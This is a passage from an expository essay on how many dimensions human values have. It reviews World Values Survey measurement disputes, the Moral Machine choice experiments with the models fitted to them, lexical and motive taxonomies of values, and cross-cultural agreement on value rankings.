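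The nine factors are not a reliable count of values either. The 30 variables include age, sex and education, so one factor describes a gap in schooling between generations and another depends partly on whether the respondent is a woman. Tausch and Heshmati advise caution about the ninth factor because its eigenvalue is barely larger than those of the factors they discarded. Kaiser's rule also tends to keep too many factors. Still, their study shows that attitudes to petty fraud vary in ways that the two-axis map leaves out.

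Researchers who compare countries have also proposed different pairs of axes, with different names and items. *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?* (2022) tested whether these models conflict. The study took account of criticisms of Inglehart's choice of items and still reproduced his two dimensions. The researchers could match these dimensions to those of other published models by rotating the axes by various angles. They concluded that no placement of the axes is right or wrong.

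Turning Inglehart's axes by 45 degrees, for example, would produce one axis from roughly poor to rich countries. The other would contrast secular countries where people put security first, such as Russia, with more religious countries where people emphasise self-expression, such as the United States. The countries would stay where they are, but "economic development" would look like one dimension of culture instead of a cause of two dimensions.

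This agreement is good evidence that the map shows a real pattern in national averages, since different lists of items produce much the same plane. It is weaker evidence that there are exactly two dimensions, because all the models the study compared had two. The study's stated reason for considering two-dimensional models was the need for a "simple and graspable" account of culture. The same data could contain a third dimension without affecting how closely the first two agree across models.

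### Do the answers mean the same thing everywhere?

The map also relies on average answers being comparable between countries such as Nigeria and Norway, which requires the strictest form of measurement invariance. Critics doubt that the survey's value measures meet even the weakest form, configural invariance.

*Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016) describes an early attempt by Rudnev and Hermann Dülmer to test the self-expression index. The items behaved so differently between countries that the software could not estimate the models. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods then published a test of both axes using surveys from 1981 to 2014. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) reports their conclusion that the survey's value measures are mostly not comparable "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". They allowed that Welzel's newer measures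 might be getting closer to concepts that work worldwide.

Those newer measures include an index of *emancipative values*, which Welzel developed from the self-expression axis. Its 12 items fall into four groups: autonomy (raising independent children), choice (accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality), equality (women's opportunities) and voice (free speech and having a say in decisions). Much of the later dispute concerns this index, though both sides also apply their arguments to the original axes.

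Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied that their critics were using the wrong test. They accepted that the items may be uncorrelated among individuals. But they were trying to measure the culture of whole societies, and they argued that patterns among national averages are real even if they don't appear among individuals. They also argued that an index can be useful even if its parts do not correlate. The Human Development Index, for instance, would still describe living conditions if income and life expectancy were unrelated. On this view, researchers should judge an index by what it predicts. Welzel and Inglehart's measures explain 60% to 80% of the variation in several dozen indicators of development and institutions across about 100 countries.

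The map may still be a valid description of countries under this defence, but it then shows much less about how many dimensions human values have. If an index combines items by definition, the researcher partly decides the number of dimensions. And if the items need not correlate among individuals, their pattern across countries does not show how any individual's values are organised.

Sokolov tested the emancipative values index across ten cultural zones and found that even configural invariance failed. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, very low or not statistically significant. Using a method that tolerates small differences between countries, Sokolov found that only the "choice" component was comparable across all those tested.

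Sokolov also challenged the idea that averaging takes care of measurement error. Person *i* in country *g* gives the answer

*y<sub>ig</sub>* = *η<sub>ig</sub>* + *u<sub>g</sub>* + *e<sub>ig</sub>*

where *η* is the person's real attitude, *e* is a random slip, and *u* is an error that affects everyone in the country, such as a poor translation or a shared habit of choosing extreme answers. Averaging removes *e* but leaves *u* untouched. If *u* pushes the answers to several questions in the same direction, it also raises the correlations between national averages.

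Suppose people in all three countries in the invented table above really have the attitudes of country A, but everyone in B ticks one point too high on both questions and everyone in C ticks two points too high. The table would be the same, but the perfect correlation between the averages would come entirely from how people use the scale.

Sokolov could check the effect in only one real case, and it was small there. National averages on "choice" correlated at −0.50 with willingness to fight for one's country, and at −0.44 after correcting for error in the "choice" scores. Sokolov accepts that this bias is not critical, that national differences in answering style are often modest, and that the results do not overturn the general theory of how development changes values. The other components might be more biased, but Sokolov could not correct them in the same way because they lacked invariance.

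Sokolov's results on prediction are more informative about the number of dimensions. The full index explained 68.5% of the variation between countries in a measure of effective democracy, while "choice" and "equality", entered separately, explained 66.1%. "Voice" added nothing significant once either of these was in the model, even though it is the component most closely related to democracy in subject. A strong correlation between an index and an outcome does not show that every part of the index contributes.

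Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) offered another explanation for the failed tests in *Non-invariance?*, first published in 2021. They argued that correlations differ between countries largely because answer scales have a top and a bottom. Suppose people can answer two statements only with yes or no. In a country where half the people agree with each statement, the answers can correlate perfectly. In a country where half agree with the first and 95% agree with the second, the correlation cannot exceed 0.23. This limit would make the items fail an invariance test even if people in both countries understood the statements in the same way.

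The arithmetic is correct, and van der Eijk and Rose found that the same problem produces spurious factors. But Sokolov had used an estimation method designed for answers in ordered categories, and the loadings still differed between zones. Limited scales therefore probably explain some of the failures but not all.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied that Welzel's team had not given enough theoretical justification for treating values as an index that researchers define rather than a trait that causes people's answers. They also objected to using correlations with outside variables as proof of validity, because comparing those correlations already assumes that the scores are comparable. For instance, if the habit of ticking high numbers in the invented table also affected a survey measure of democracy, the biased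 scores would predict that measure very well. This objection is weaker for outcomes not measured by surveys, such as life expectancy.

Sokolov notes that two of the critics who contributed to the 2022 answer, Bart Meuleman and Daniel Oberski, had earlier argued that even when a scale fails the test, the resulting bias often makes little practical difference. *Against the Mainstream*, a further reply from Welzel's team, claims to prove mathematically that differences in averages on limited scales produce non-invariance. The proof shows that a failed test can be misleading, but it cannot show that any particular national average is free of bias.

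### The map in AI research

AI researchers have begun to use the two axes to describe individual users. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can adapt to people with different values. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The researchers used the ten items behind the map to sort about 94,000 respondents from the latest survey into four groups, based on whether they were traditional or secular and whether they favoured survival or self-expression. The largest group, with 41% of respondents, was traditional and survival-oriented.

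They justify the two axes by saying that these explain 70–75% of the variance between countries. But they use the axes to classify individuals, and in Inglehart and Baker's analysis the axes explained 39% of the variance between individuals. Sorting people into four groups loses further information, because two respondents with nearly the same scores can be put in different groups, while a moderate and an extreme traditionalist can be put in the same one.

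The benchmark uses more than these four groups. Ghate and colleagues built 18 value profiles from the respondents, each with about 200 statements of what the person thinks, and combined them with 16 preferences about writing style. A model had to choose between two answers to a user's question, such as whether family is important. The questions covered the ten map items and 14 others from the survey. The researchers wanted a controlled test and acknowledge that real conversations would be more complicated and probably harder for the models.

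Without any information about the user, the reward model that did best overall chose correctly 42% of the time. With the full profile, it reached about 75%. When the researchers supplied only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy rose above 99%, partly because they had kept only conversations that a strong model judged perfectly under that condition. The gap between 75% and 99% shows how hard it was for models to find the relevant opinion among 200. A user's position on two axes would not have revealed that opinion, at least for someone whose view of immigration or family differs from their group's typical view.

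## The Moral Machine and other choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people pick between options that differ in several ways at once, and researchers work out from many such choices how much each difference counted. If tenants were asked in a questionnaire how much rent, quiet and location matter to them in a flat, most would probably call all three important. In a choice experiment, they would instead choose between pairs of imaginary flats, with the rent, noise and location of each drawn at random. Flats near a station would be neither cheaper nor quieter on average than the others, so if tenants picked them more often, location would be the reason.

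Unlike a factor analysis, such an experiment also detects what everyone wants. If every tenant wants quiet equally, quiet will still have a large effect on which flats they choose. The usual measure of that effect is the *average marginal component effect*, the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes and the others vary as the researchers designed. The experiment can measure only the effects of attributes the researchers included.

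### Forty million decisions about a driverless car

The largest experiment of this kind on a moral subject is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. It shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another, and the user clicks on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site was available in ten languages, and about 2.3 million people took part.

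Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session consists of 13 dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other 12 test six contrasts, twice each:

- humans against pets
- more characters against fewer
- younger against older
- higher social status against lower
- fit against large
- women against men

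The dilemmas also vary in three features of the situation: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. With the attributes above, these make nine attributes and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

The Moral Machine's designers fixed its nine attributes before anyone had made a decision, so the data could not have produced any other number. If the designers had also varied whether a character had children, there would have been ten effects to report. Some characters outside the nine attributes also influenced choices. For example, users spared pregnant women more often than almost any other character, and spared criminals less often than dogs.

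The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also preferred to spare people crossing legally and people of higher status. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people, and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course.

### What an effect of 0.49 means

The effect of age was 0.49, which means that the probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. In each age dilemma, either a younger group or an older group survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Users therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The effect of inaction was only 0.06, so users let the car stay on course about 53% of the time.

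These figures depend on the mix of dilemmas. Suppose half the age dilemmas had set young against young or old against old. In those, a group would survive half the time on average, whatever its age. The overall survival rate would be 62.25% for young groups, halfway between 74.5% and 50%, and 37.75% for old groups. The effect would fall by half, to 0.245, even though no user had changed their mind. In their supplementary material, Awad and colleagues expect that adding such dilemmas in equal numbers would halve five of the nine effects and increase three others. The effects therefore measure how much each attribute mattered in this game and are not fixed weights that people hold.

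The same average effect can also come from very different patterns of individual choices. An effect of 0.49 for age would appear if about three-quarters of users always saved the young and the rest always saved the old, or if every user saved the young in about three dilemmas out of four, depending on what else was at stake. An effect of zero for gender could appear even if gender decided every choice, with half the users always saving women and the other half always saving men.

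### Differences between users and between countries

Among Moral Machine users, 492,921 answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics had an effect as large as 0.1 on any of the nine preferences. Men were a little less inclined than women to spare female characters, and more religious users were a little more inclined to spare humans over pets. No group reversed a preference. For instance, both men and women preferred to spare female characters.

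Similar averages do not show that individuals nearly agree. Progressives and conservatives could have almost the same average preference even if people within each group differed widely, much as people within one country differ on the questions behind the World Values Survey map.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues computed the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put the effects on a common scale, so that each varied equally between countries, and applied *hierarchical clustering*. In this method, each country starts as its own cluster. The software merges the two most similar clusters and repeats this until only one is left. The result is a tree, which researchers can cut at any height to get as many clusters as they like.

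Awad and colleagues cut the tree into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster. Users in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and fit people. In the supplementary material, they cut the same tree into nine clusters to compare them with the nine cultural groups on Inglehart and Welzel's map.

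The correlations between the nine effects are a better guide to the number of dimensions than the number of effects or clusters. The three clusters are groups of countries, which could lie along a single line or differ on all nine effects. Across the 130 countries, those that most favoured saving more lives also tended to favour the young (a correlation of 0.65), but few other pairs of effects were closely related. The 36 published correlations imply a participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions, of about 6.6 out of a possible nine. For the ten items behind the World Values Survey map, the figure was between 3.0 and 3.5.

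The contrast has at least two causes. Inglehart and Welzel chose items that go together, whereas the Moral Machine's designers chose attributes that they could vary separately. Some countries also had just over 100 respondents, so their effects contain a lot of random error. This error raises the participation ratio, so the true figure is probably below 6.6.

Some of the differences between countries are systematic, however. The more culturally distant a country was from the United States, as measured with the World Values Survey, the more its users' choices differed from those of American users (a correlation of 0.49). Users in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly (a correlation of 0.41).

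### Weights for features

Knowing nine average effects is different from knowing how many considerations one needs to predict a choice. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tried to predict Moral Machine decisions from abstract features. Their model translates 24 variables, for the 20 characters and for factors such as traffic lights, into 18 features such as "female", "old", "doctor" and "non-human". Each person has a weight for each feature. The value of an outcome is the sum of these weights over everyone the car spares, and the probability that the person chooses to swerve is

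*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*U*</sup>)

where *U* is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course.

For example, a person might have a weight of 0.7 for "young", 0.2 for "female" and −0.3 for "old". If swerving saves a girl and staying on course saves an old man, *U* is 0.9 − (−0.3) = 1.2, and the person has a 77% chance of choosing to swerve.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on the first 13 decisions of each of 10,000 users. They trained it on the first eight decisions from each person in samples of 4 to 128 users, and used it to predict the other five. The model predicted better when it used abstract features than when it gave each character a separate value. Allowing each person to have different weights improved the predictions further, provided the model also learned what people in the group had in common. When the model treated users as unrelated, eight decisions from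 each were too few, and adding users did not help.

This model represents considerations and factors separately. The 18 weights are considerations within one person. The model also includes the correlations between weights across people, which a factor analysis would summarise. For example, people who care more about babies may also care more about pregnant women. One weight can then be used to estimate the other, which helps when a person has made only eight decisions. But predicting whether someone would save a baby or a pregnant woman still requires both weights. The researchers drew up the list of features themselves, so the number 18 is not a finding.

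### How many weights are enough?

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed a much larger dataset of 12,478,340 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted a series of simple models to 80% of the decisions and tested them on the rest. For comparison, they trained a neural network on the same data, because it can learn almost any pattern, though it is hard to interpret. All these models predict what people in general will choose, using no information about who is choosing.

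| What the model takes into account | Weights | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All characters count equally | 1 | 57.1% |
| Humans and animals count differently | 2 | 63.0% |
| Each of the 20 characters has its own value | 20 | 73.2% |
| Also penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 22 | 76.3% |
| Also the six contrasts, such as young against old | 28 | 77.1% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 77.4% |

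Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two weights are clearly too few, but a few dozen predict nearly as well as thousands. The network outperformed the simple models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions, so its advantage would not have shown up in a laboratory study of ordinary size.

Even the network was wrong more than a fifth of the time, largely because people facing the same dilemma disagree. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), a follow-up by the same researchers with 15,226,477 decisions, estimated the highest possible accuracy for a model given only the dilemma. Predicting the more common answer to each dilemma was correct 80.4% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the network. The true maximum is probably lower, because this method used the same decisions it was predicting. Most of the network's errors therefore come from differences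 between people or from one person's inconsistency, and more information about the dilemma would not remove them.

The answer applies only to the Moral Machine game, in which 42 variables completely describe each dilemma. A few dozen weights are enough partly because the designers left out nearly everything else that could matter in an accident. For example, nobody in the game is the user's relative, and every death is certain.

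### Considerations that interact

A model can predict well on average and still be badly wrong about particular cases. In one dilemma, a car will hit a pregnant woman crossing illegally unless it swerves into a cat crossing legally. About 78% of users saved the woman. The model with 22 weights predicted 41%, while the network predicted 80%.

The simple model fails because it just adds considerations together. It penalises the woman's illegal crossing and the swerve, which together outweigh the difference in value between a woman and a cat. For most users, illegal crossing and swerving seem to matter much less when the alternative victim is an animal. This is an *interaction*, in which the importance of one consideration depends on another. The mayor who gives a public contract to an unqualified sister was a hypothetical example of an interaction.

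Interactions are hard to find by trial and error, because a simple list of the game's three-way combinations has more than 11,000 entries. Agrawal and colleagues instead looked for dilemmas where the simple model disagreed most with the neural network, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, added a matching feature to the simple model, and repeated the process.

They compared the model with the network rather than with the raw answers because the largest mismatches with the raw answers were often flukes. In the most extreme case, more than 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice.

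After four rounds, the simple model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. The researchers then tested three of the interactions in new experiments, having registered their predictions in advance:

- **Criminals.** When the choice was between a person and a dog, participants saved a criminal 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people. The general rule of putting humans before animals applied only weakly to criminals.
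- **Children and the law.** Participants penalised a group for crossing illegally less when it consisted only of a child than when an adult was with the child. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant.
- **Benefit of the doubt.** Some crossings had no signal, so nobody could tell whether the pedestrians were breaking the law. When the car was heading for an athlete, participants treated the case as halfway between legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for a large person, they treated it almost as if that person were crossing illegally. The same happened with women and men, with men in the position of the large person.

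Together, the features added in the four rounds improved average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. But in the dilemma with the pregnant woman and the cat, ignoring an interaction caused an error of 37 points and reversed the predicted choice. The number of considerations a model needs therefore depends on whether it must be right in most cases or nearly all.

### Who took part

The Moral Machine's users chose to visit the site, and they were not typical of their countries. About 70% were male, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues tried to correct for this in the United States by giving more weight to users from groups under-represented relative to census data on age, gender, income and education. The order and direction of the effects stayed the same, except for the small effect of being a pedestrian rather than a passenger.

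This result is reassuring about those four characteristics, but the correction assumes that an older woman who plays an online game about car crashes has the same preferences as one who does not. The researchers did not repeat the correction for the other 129 countries, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

### No option to treat people equally

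A more basic objection is that users had to choose one group to die. Someone who believed a car should ignore gender still had to click on either the men or the women. Even a slight leaning among such users would appear in the results as a preference.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, to test how much the available answers affect the results. One randomly chosen group had to pick between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also answer that the car should treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% favoured saving women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

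Bigman and Gray suspected people might like the third option only because it did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers personal features such as age and gender.

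In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argued that users who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves when choosing. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been near zero. They also pointed out that answers to the new question depended on its wording. A car that treats everyone equally sounds better than one that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately, although both phrases describe the same car. Even the milder rewording in the second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

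They also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after their 13 decisions, had adjusted sliders to show how much each of the nine attributes should matter. Users could choose equal treatment by setting a slider to its midpoint. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, inaction and the choice between pedestrians and passengers, the most common answer was equal treatment. The two sets of answers conflicted most clearly on social status, as users had favoured high-status characters in their decisions but preferred equal treatment on the sliders.

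Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier decisions rather than at the midpoint, which may have discouraged users from moving it far. But Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analyzed only the sliders that users had moved.

The two sides therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Both sets of data show that most people do not want cars to discriminate by gender, fitness or status. The main disagreement is about age. According to Awad and colleagues, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while slider users clearly favoured the young. Differences in the wording, the scale or the participants could each explain this, and neither study separates their effects.

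The dispute also revealed that the nine attributes could not represent equal treatment. They describe the victims and the situation, while equal treatment is a principle about how the car should decide. A user who has no opinion about gender and a user who thinks it outrageous for a car to consider gender would both produce an effect of zero, though only the second would object to a car that discriminates. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the game that forces people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted racist cars on the road.

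### Choices with real money

Choices in the Moral Machine had no real consequences, so users had little reason to think hard. Economists often pay participants according to their choices. In *Econographics*, Jonathan Chapman and colleagues measured 21 economic behaviours this way, including generosity and attitudes to risk, and used principal component analysis to reduce them to six components.

Although the data come from choices, six is again a count of the ways people differ, not of the considerations each person weighs. Some of the behaviours, such as overconfidence, are not values.

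## Values that questionnaires omit or that nearly everyone shares

Like choice experiments, questionnaires miss any values their designers leave out. Factor analysis also misses values that everyone rates alike, such as clean water in the hypothetical town. Researchers can look for omitted values by starting from a longer list, but they have to look for shared values in the average ratings.

### Values from the dictionary

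Personality psychologists identified the Big Five traits largely by collecting words that describe people, assuming that a language has words for whatever its speakers find important. Other psychologists have since used the same method to study values.

Wilkowski, Fetterman and colleagues (2019), in *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals*, collected 1,060 English words that refer to goals. Two samples totaling 1,026 people rated how committed they were to approaching or avoiding these goals. Principal component analysis gave four components that replicated: prominence, inclusiveness, negativity prevention and tradition. The same four appeared when the researchers tested a shorter questionnaire on another 1,396 people.

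This list is more than 18 times as long as Schwartz's 57 items, yet it produced only four components, the same number as his broad groups of values. But the two samples together had fewer people than the list had words, which makes small components hard to distinguish from chance patterns. Four is therefore a reasonable count of the large, repeatable differences in people's goals, but there may be smaller ones that the study could not detect.

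Counts from other languages are somewhat higher. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* used ratings of 641 Dutch words by 634 people and of 496 German words by 456 people. The researchers extracted solutions with one to eight factors in each language and traced the order in which the factors emerged. They could compare the two languages on only 168 shared items. In Spanish, 566 value words gave seven factors, including one for family and one for love and happiness. The seven factors did not fully match those from earlier studies.

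Boele de Raad has led much of this research. He and his team argued that drawing a list of values from a theory creates problems that drawing it from a dictionary might avoid. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), Schwartz largely dismissed these problems and pointed to links between the team's factors and his own theory. *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, the reply by De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017), focused on how well each approach covers the full range of values.

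Taking value words from the dictionary has an advantage in coverage, because researchers without a theory have less reason to leave out a word that fits badly. Smallenbroek and colleagues, by contrast, removed "salvation" from Rokeach's list before recovering Schwartz's circle from it. But the dictionary also misses values that English has no single word for, such as wanting to leave money to one's descendants or not wanting to relive the same perfect day forever.

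### Goals that most people avoid

Lists of values also tend to leave out bad goals. In *What is the “Opposite” of a Value?*, Wilkowski, Williamson and colleagues (2022) studied "vices", which they define as goals that the average person is committed to avoiding. They found three factors in ratings from 504 undergraduates and 257 online participants: elitism, rebellion and disrepute.

The researchers then mapped these vices together with Schwartz's values, using two further samples of 280 and 261 people. Universalism lay opposite elitism, tradition opposite rebellion, and self-enhancement opposite disrepute. On Schwartz's circle, each of these three values lies opposite another value instead of a vice.

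Leaving out a value can therefore change how the remaining values appear to relate to each other. Some value on any list has to be furthest from universalism. If the list contains only things that people generally approve of, that value is power, but once elitism is added, power is no longer the furthest. This fits Steinmetz and colleagues' finding that opposite values on the circle are nearly uncorrelated in uncentred answers. People can care about both power and everyone's welfare, but looking down on others is much less compatible with caring about everyone's welfare.

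### Sorting human motives

A third kind of list comes from the research literature on motivation. Chulef, Read and Walsh gathered 135 motives from it, put each one on a card, and asked people to group the cards that belonged together.

*Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (Talevich, Read and colleagues, 2017) describes what this list had missed. Nearly all of the list's motives were things to seek rather than avoid, and it had nothing on purity, empathy or being on time. Many of these gaps had not shown up in an extensive literature review. The researchers noticed them through a separate study, in which people read descriptions of characters with particular personality traits and listed the motives such characters would have.

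The new list had 161 motives, and 489 people living in the United States sorted them into groups on a computer. Sorting took about 45 minutes, whereas rating the similarity of all 12,880 possible pairs would have taken about 11 hours. The researchers counted how often people put two motives in the same group and used hierarchical clustering to build a tree from these counts, as Awad and colleagues did with countries.

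The tree has three main branches: meaning, communion (relations with other people) and agency (acting effectively in the world). These divide into nine clusters and, at the most detailed level, into 44. The three senior researchers chose the 44 by inspecting the tree, after "a fair amount of discussion and debate". Health, which Schwartz and colleagues noticed but left off their list of 19 values, is one of the nine. The 44 include appreciating beauty and emotional intimacy with a partner, which are not separate values among the 19. They also include avoiding effort, which is a motive but not something many people would call one of their values.

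The number 44 counts the kinds of goal people can tell apart, not the ways people differ from one another. Talevich and colleagues asked participants to set their own values aside when grouping the goals, so an atheist could put "pleasing God" and "achieving salvation" together without wanting either. They chose this task because, in their view, importance ratings measure how people divide limited time and effort among their motives, while similarity judgments measure how the motives are related in content. They cite an earlier study in which an analysis of importance ratings of 56 motives did not group motives with similar meanings.

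This distinction explains how the same people's goals could form four components and 44 clusters. People who want a close marriage may usually want close friends too, which would put both goals in one component. A sorter could still put them in separate clusters because marriage and friendship are different things.

### A tally of 453

The largest number in this literature is the 453 "value dimensions" that Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected from 44 existing psychological questionnaires for *ValueBench*, a test of the values that language models express.

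This is a tally of labels. The collection contains questions and definitions but no human answers, so it has no correlations that could be used to estimate the number of factors. Many of the labels do not refer to values, because the questionnaires also cover personality, such as sociability, and beliefs about the world, such as the belief that fate determines events. Other labels from different questionnaires overlap heavily, such as "discomfort with ambiguity" and "uncertainty avoidance". Two of the 44 questionnaires are versions of the same instrument and measure the same five things.

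The number 453 therefore counts the names psychologists have needed for what they measure. It is weak evidence about how many separate values anyone has, though researchers could use the collection to check a shorter list for gaps.

### When a longer list raises the count

New items add a factor only if several of them correlate with each other for a reason that the existing factors do not cover. The nine questions about liberty that Harper and Rhodes added to the moral foundations questionnaire did this. Words such as "fame", "rank" and "influence" might all fall under an existing component, in which case hundreds of similar words would not add another. A single question on a new topic, such as the one about religion among the 15 from the European Social Survey, cannot create a common factor.

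Adding a single question does change the participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions, but by less as the list grows. Suppose the average squared correlation between items, *r*<sup>2</sup>, is 0.04, about what it was for those 15 questions. Then 57 items would have 17.6 effective dimensions, compared with fewer than ten for the 15, and 1,060 items would have 24.4. With the same average, the number would stay below 1/*r*<sup>2</sup>, or 25, however many items were added.

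That ceiling holds if the new items are as closely related to each other and to the old items as the old items are to one another. Adding an overlooked area of life that has little to do with the rest would lower *r*<sup>2</sup> and raise the ceiling, while adding only rewordings of old items would do the opposite.

The number of clusters depends more on the length of the list. Talevich and colleagues considered some of the clusters in the earlier study unstable because they contained only two motives. Adding related motives let them treat such clusters as separate groups. The 44 clusters average fewer than four motives each, so a list of 500 motives might well support more clusters.

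### Why unanimous values disappear

Four people rate the importance of two things from 1 to 6:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedom from torture** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Wealth** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

To correlate the two items, a researcher multiplies each person's distances from the two averages, adds up the products, and divides by a figure that includes the spread of each item. The distances for wealth are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Those for freedom from torture are all zero, so both the sum and the divisor are zero. The correlation is 0/0, which is undefined, and the researcher has to drop freedom from torture before the factor analysis.

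All four people in this example care about freedom from torture at least as much as wealth, and three care about it more. But the calculation would be the same if all four had rated freedom from torture 1.

Answers to real questionnaires are seldom unanimous, but nearly unanimous answers are hardly more useful. If person 1 rated freedom from torture 5 instead of 6, its correlation with wealth would be 0.73, a strong relationship created by changing one answer by one point. Factor analysis usually gives every item the same variance, so this item would influence the result as much as wealth does. But the item only distinguishes person 1 from everyone else, and that difference could easily be a slip.

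Questionnaire designers allow for this kind of agreement about values. Schwartz's answer scale has four options for people who resemble the person described and two for people who do not. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people tend to consider it socially desirable to treat values as important, so the scale needs finer distinctions at that end. This is sensible for a questionnaire that aims to measure differences, but it also magnifies small disagreements among people who all endorse the same value.

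Nearly everyone probably wants to avoid repeating one experience forever, just as nearly everyone wants to be free from torture. Schwartz's stimulation items measure how much people want excitement, novelty and challenge, which varies a good deal. But even people with the lowest scores may just prefer a quiet life, which still has some variety from day to day.

### Correlating people instead of items

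Shared priorities do affect the results in *Q methodology*, which correlates people rather than items. Participants rank a long list of statements, and the more similar two people's rankings are, the higher their correlation. If both put freedom from torture near the top and wealth near the bottom, that agreement raises their correlation.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used this method to obtain a human standard to compare language models with. They wrote 140 moral statements, using Schwartz's 19 values as a framework and adding labels from moral foundations theory and morality as cooperation. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements into nine columns by how much each was worth prioritising as a general moral principle. Every column had a quota, with eight statements at each end and 28 in the middle, so even someone who agreed with all 140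 had to put 56 below the middle.

The researchers used parallel analysis and a scree test to settle on three factors, which they named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The first was the main factor for 22 of the 35 people, the second for eight, and the third for five. On average, leaving out one participant changed the factors little.

A factor here is a viewpoint that several people share, not a value. Each of the three viewpoints is a complete ranking of 140 statements, so there could be any number of values. The most informative result is that nearly two-thirds of the varied group fell mainly under one viewpoint, although most were under 35 and all were recruited through personal networks. Zheng and colleagues limit the result to this sample and this set of statements.

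Pooling three theories also produced uneven coverage. Of the 140 statements, 42 are about equality, justice and protection for all people. Two experts had checked the list for gaps, but no statement is mainly about stimulation, humility or control of resources, so a longer list can cover fewer topics than a shorter one.

The meaning of the lowest ranks is also unclear. Surprisingly, people with the viewpoint called empathic protection put two statements in the bottom column: that a society which tolerates widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally, and that unequal pay for the same work is unjust. The instructions described that column as "extremely unacceptable", so some participants may have put the statements there because they found homelessness and unequal pay unacceptable, which would mean they agreed with the statements.

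### How far cultures agree

Average ratings are more direct evidence of shared values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value hierarchies across cultures*, compared the average ratings in many samples with a ranking of values that combines all cultures. In 83% of the samples, the correlation was at least 0.80, so the common ranking accounted for at least 64% of the variation in average importance among values. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest, and tradition and power ranked lowest.

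The newer study of 49 cultural groups found much the same order for the 19 narrower values. The table gives the four highest, two from the middle and the three lowest. Each figure is a group's average after centring, so zero means that people consider the value as important as their values in general. For each value, half the groups fall between the figures in the two outer columns.

| Value | Lower quartile | Median group | Upper quartile |
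|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dependability | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Freedom of action | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Freedom of thought | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Personal security | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Hedonism | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Tradition | −0.94 | −0.72 | −0.33 |
| Control of resources | −1.59 | −1.33 | −0.99 |
| Dominance over people | −1.56 | −1.40 | −1.11 |

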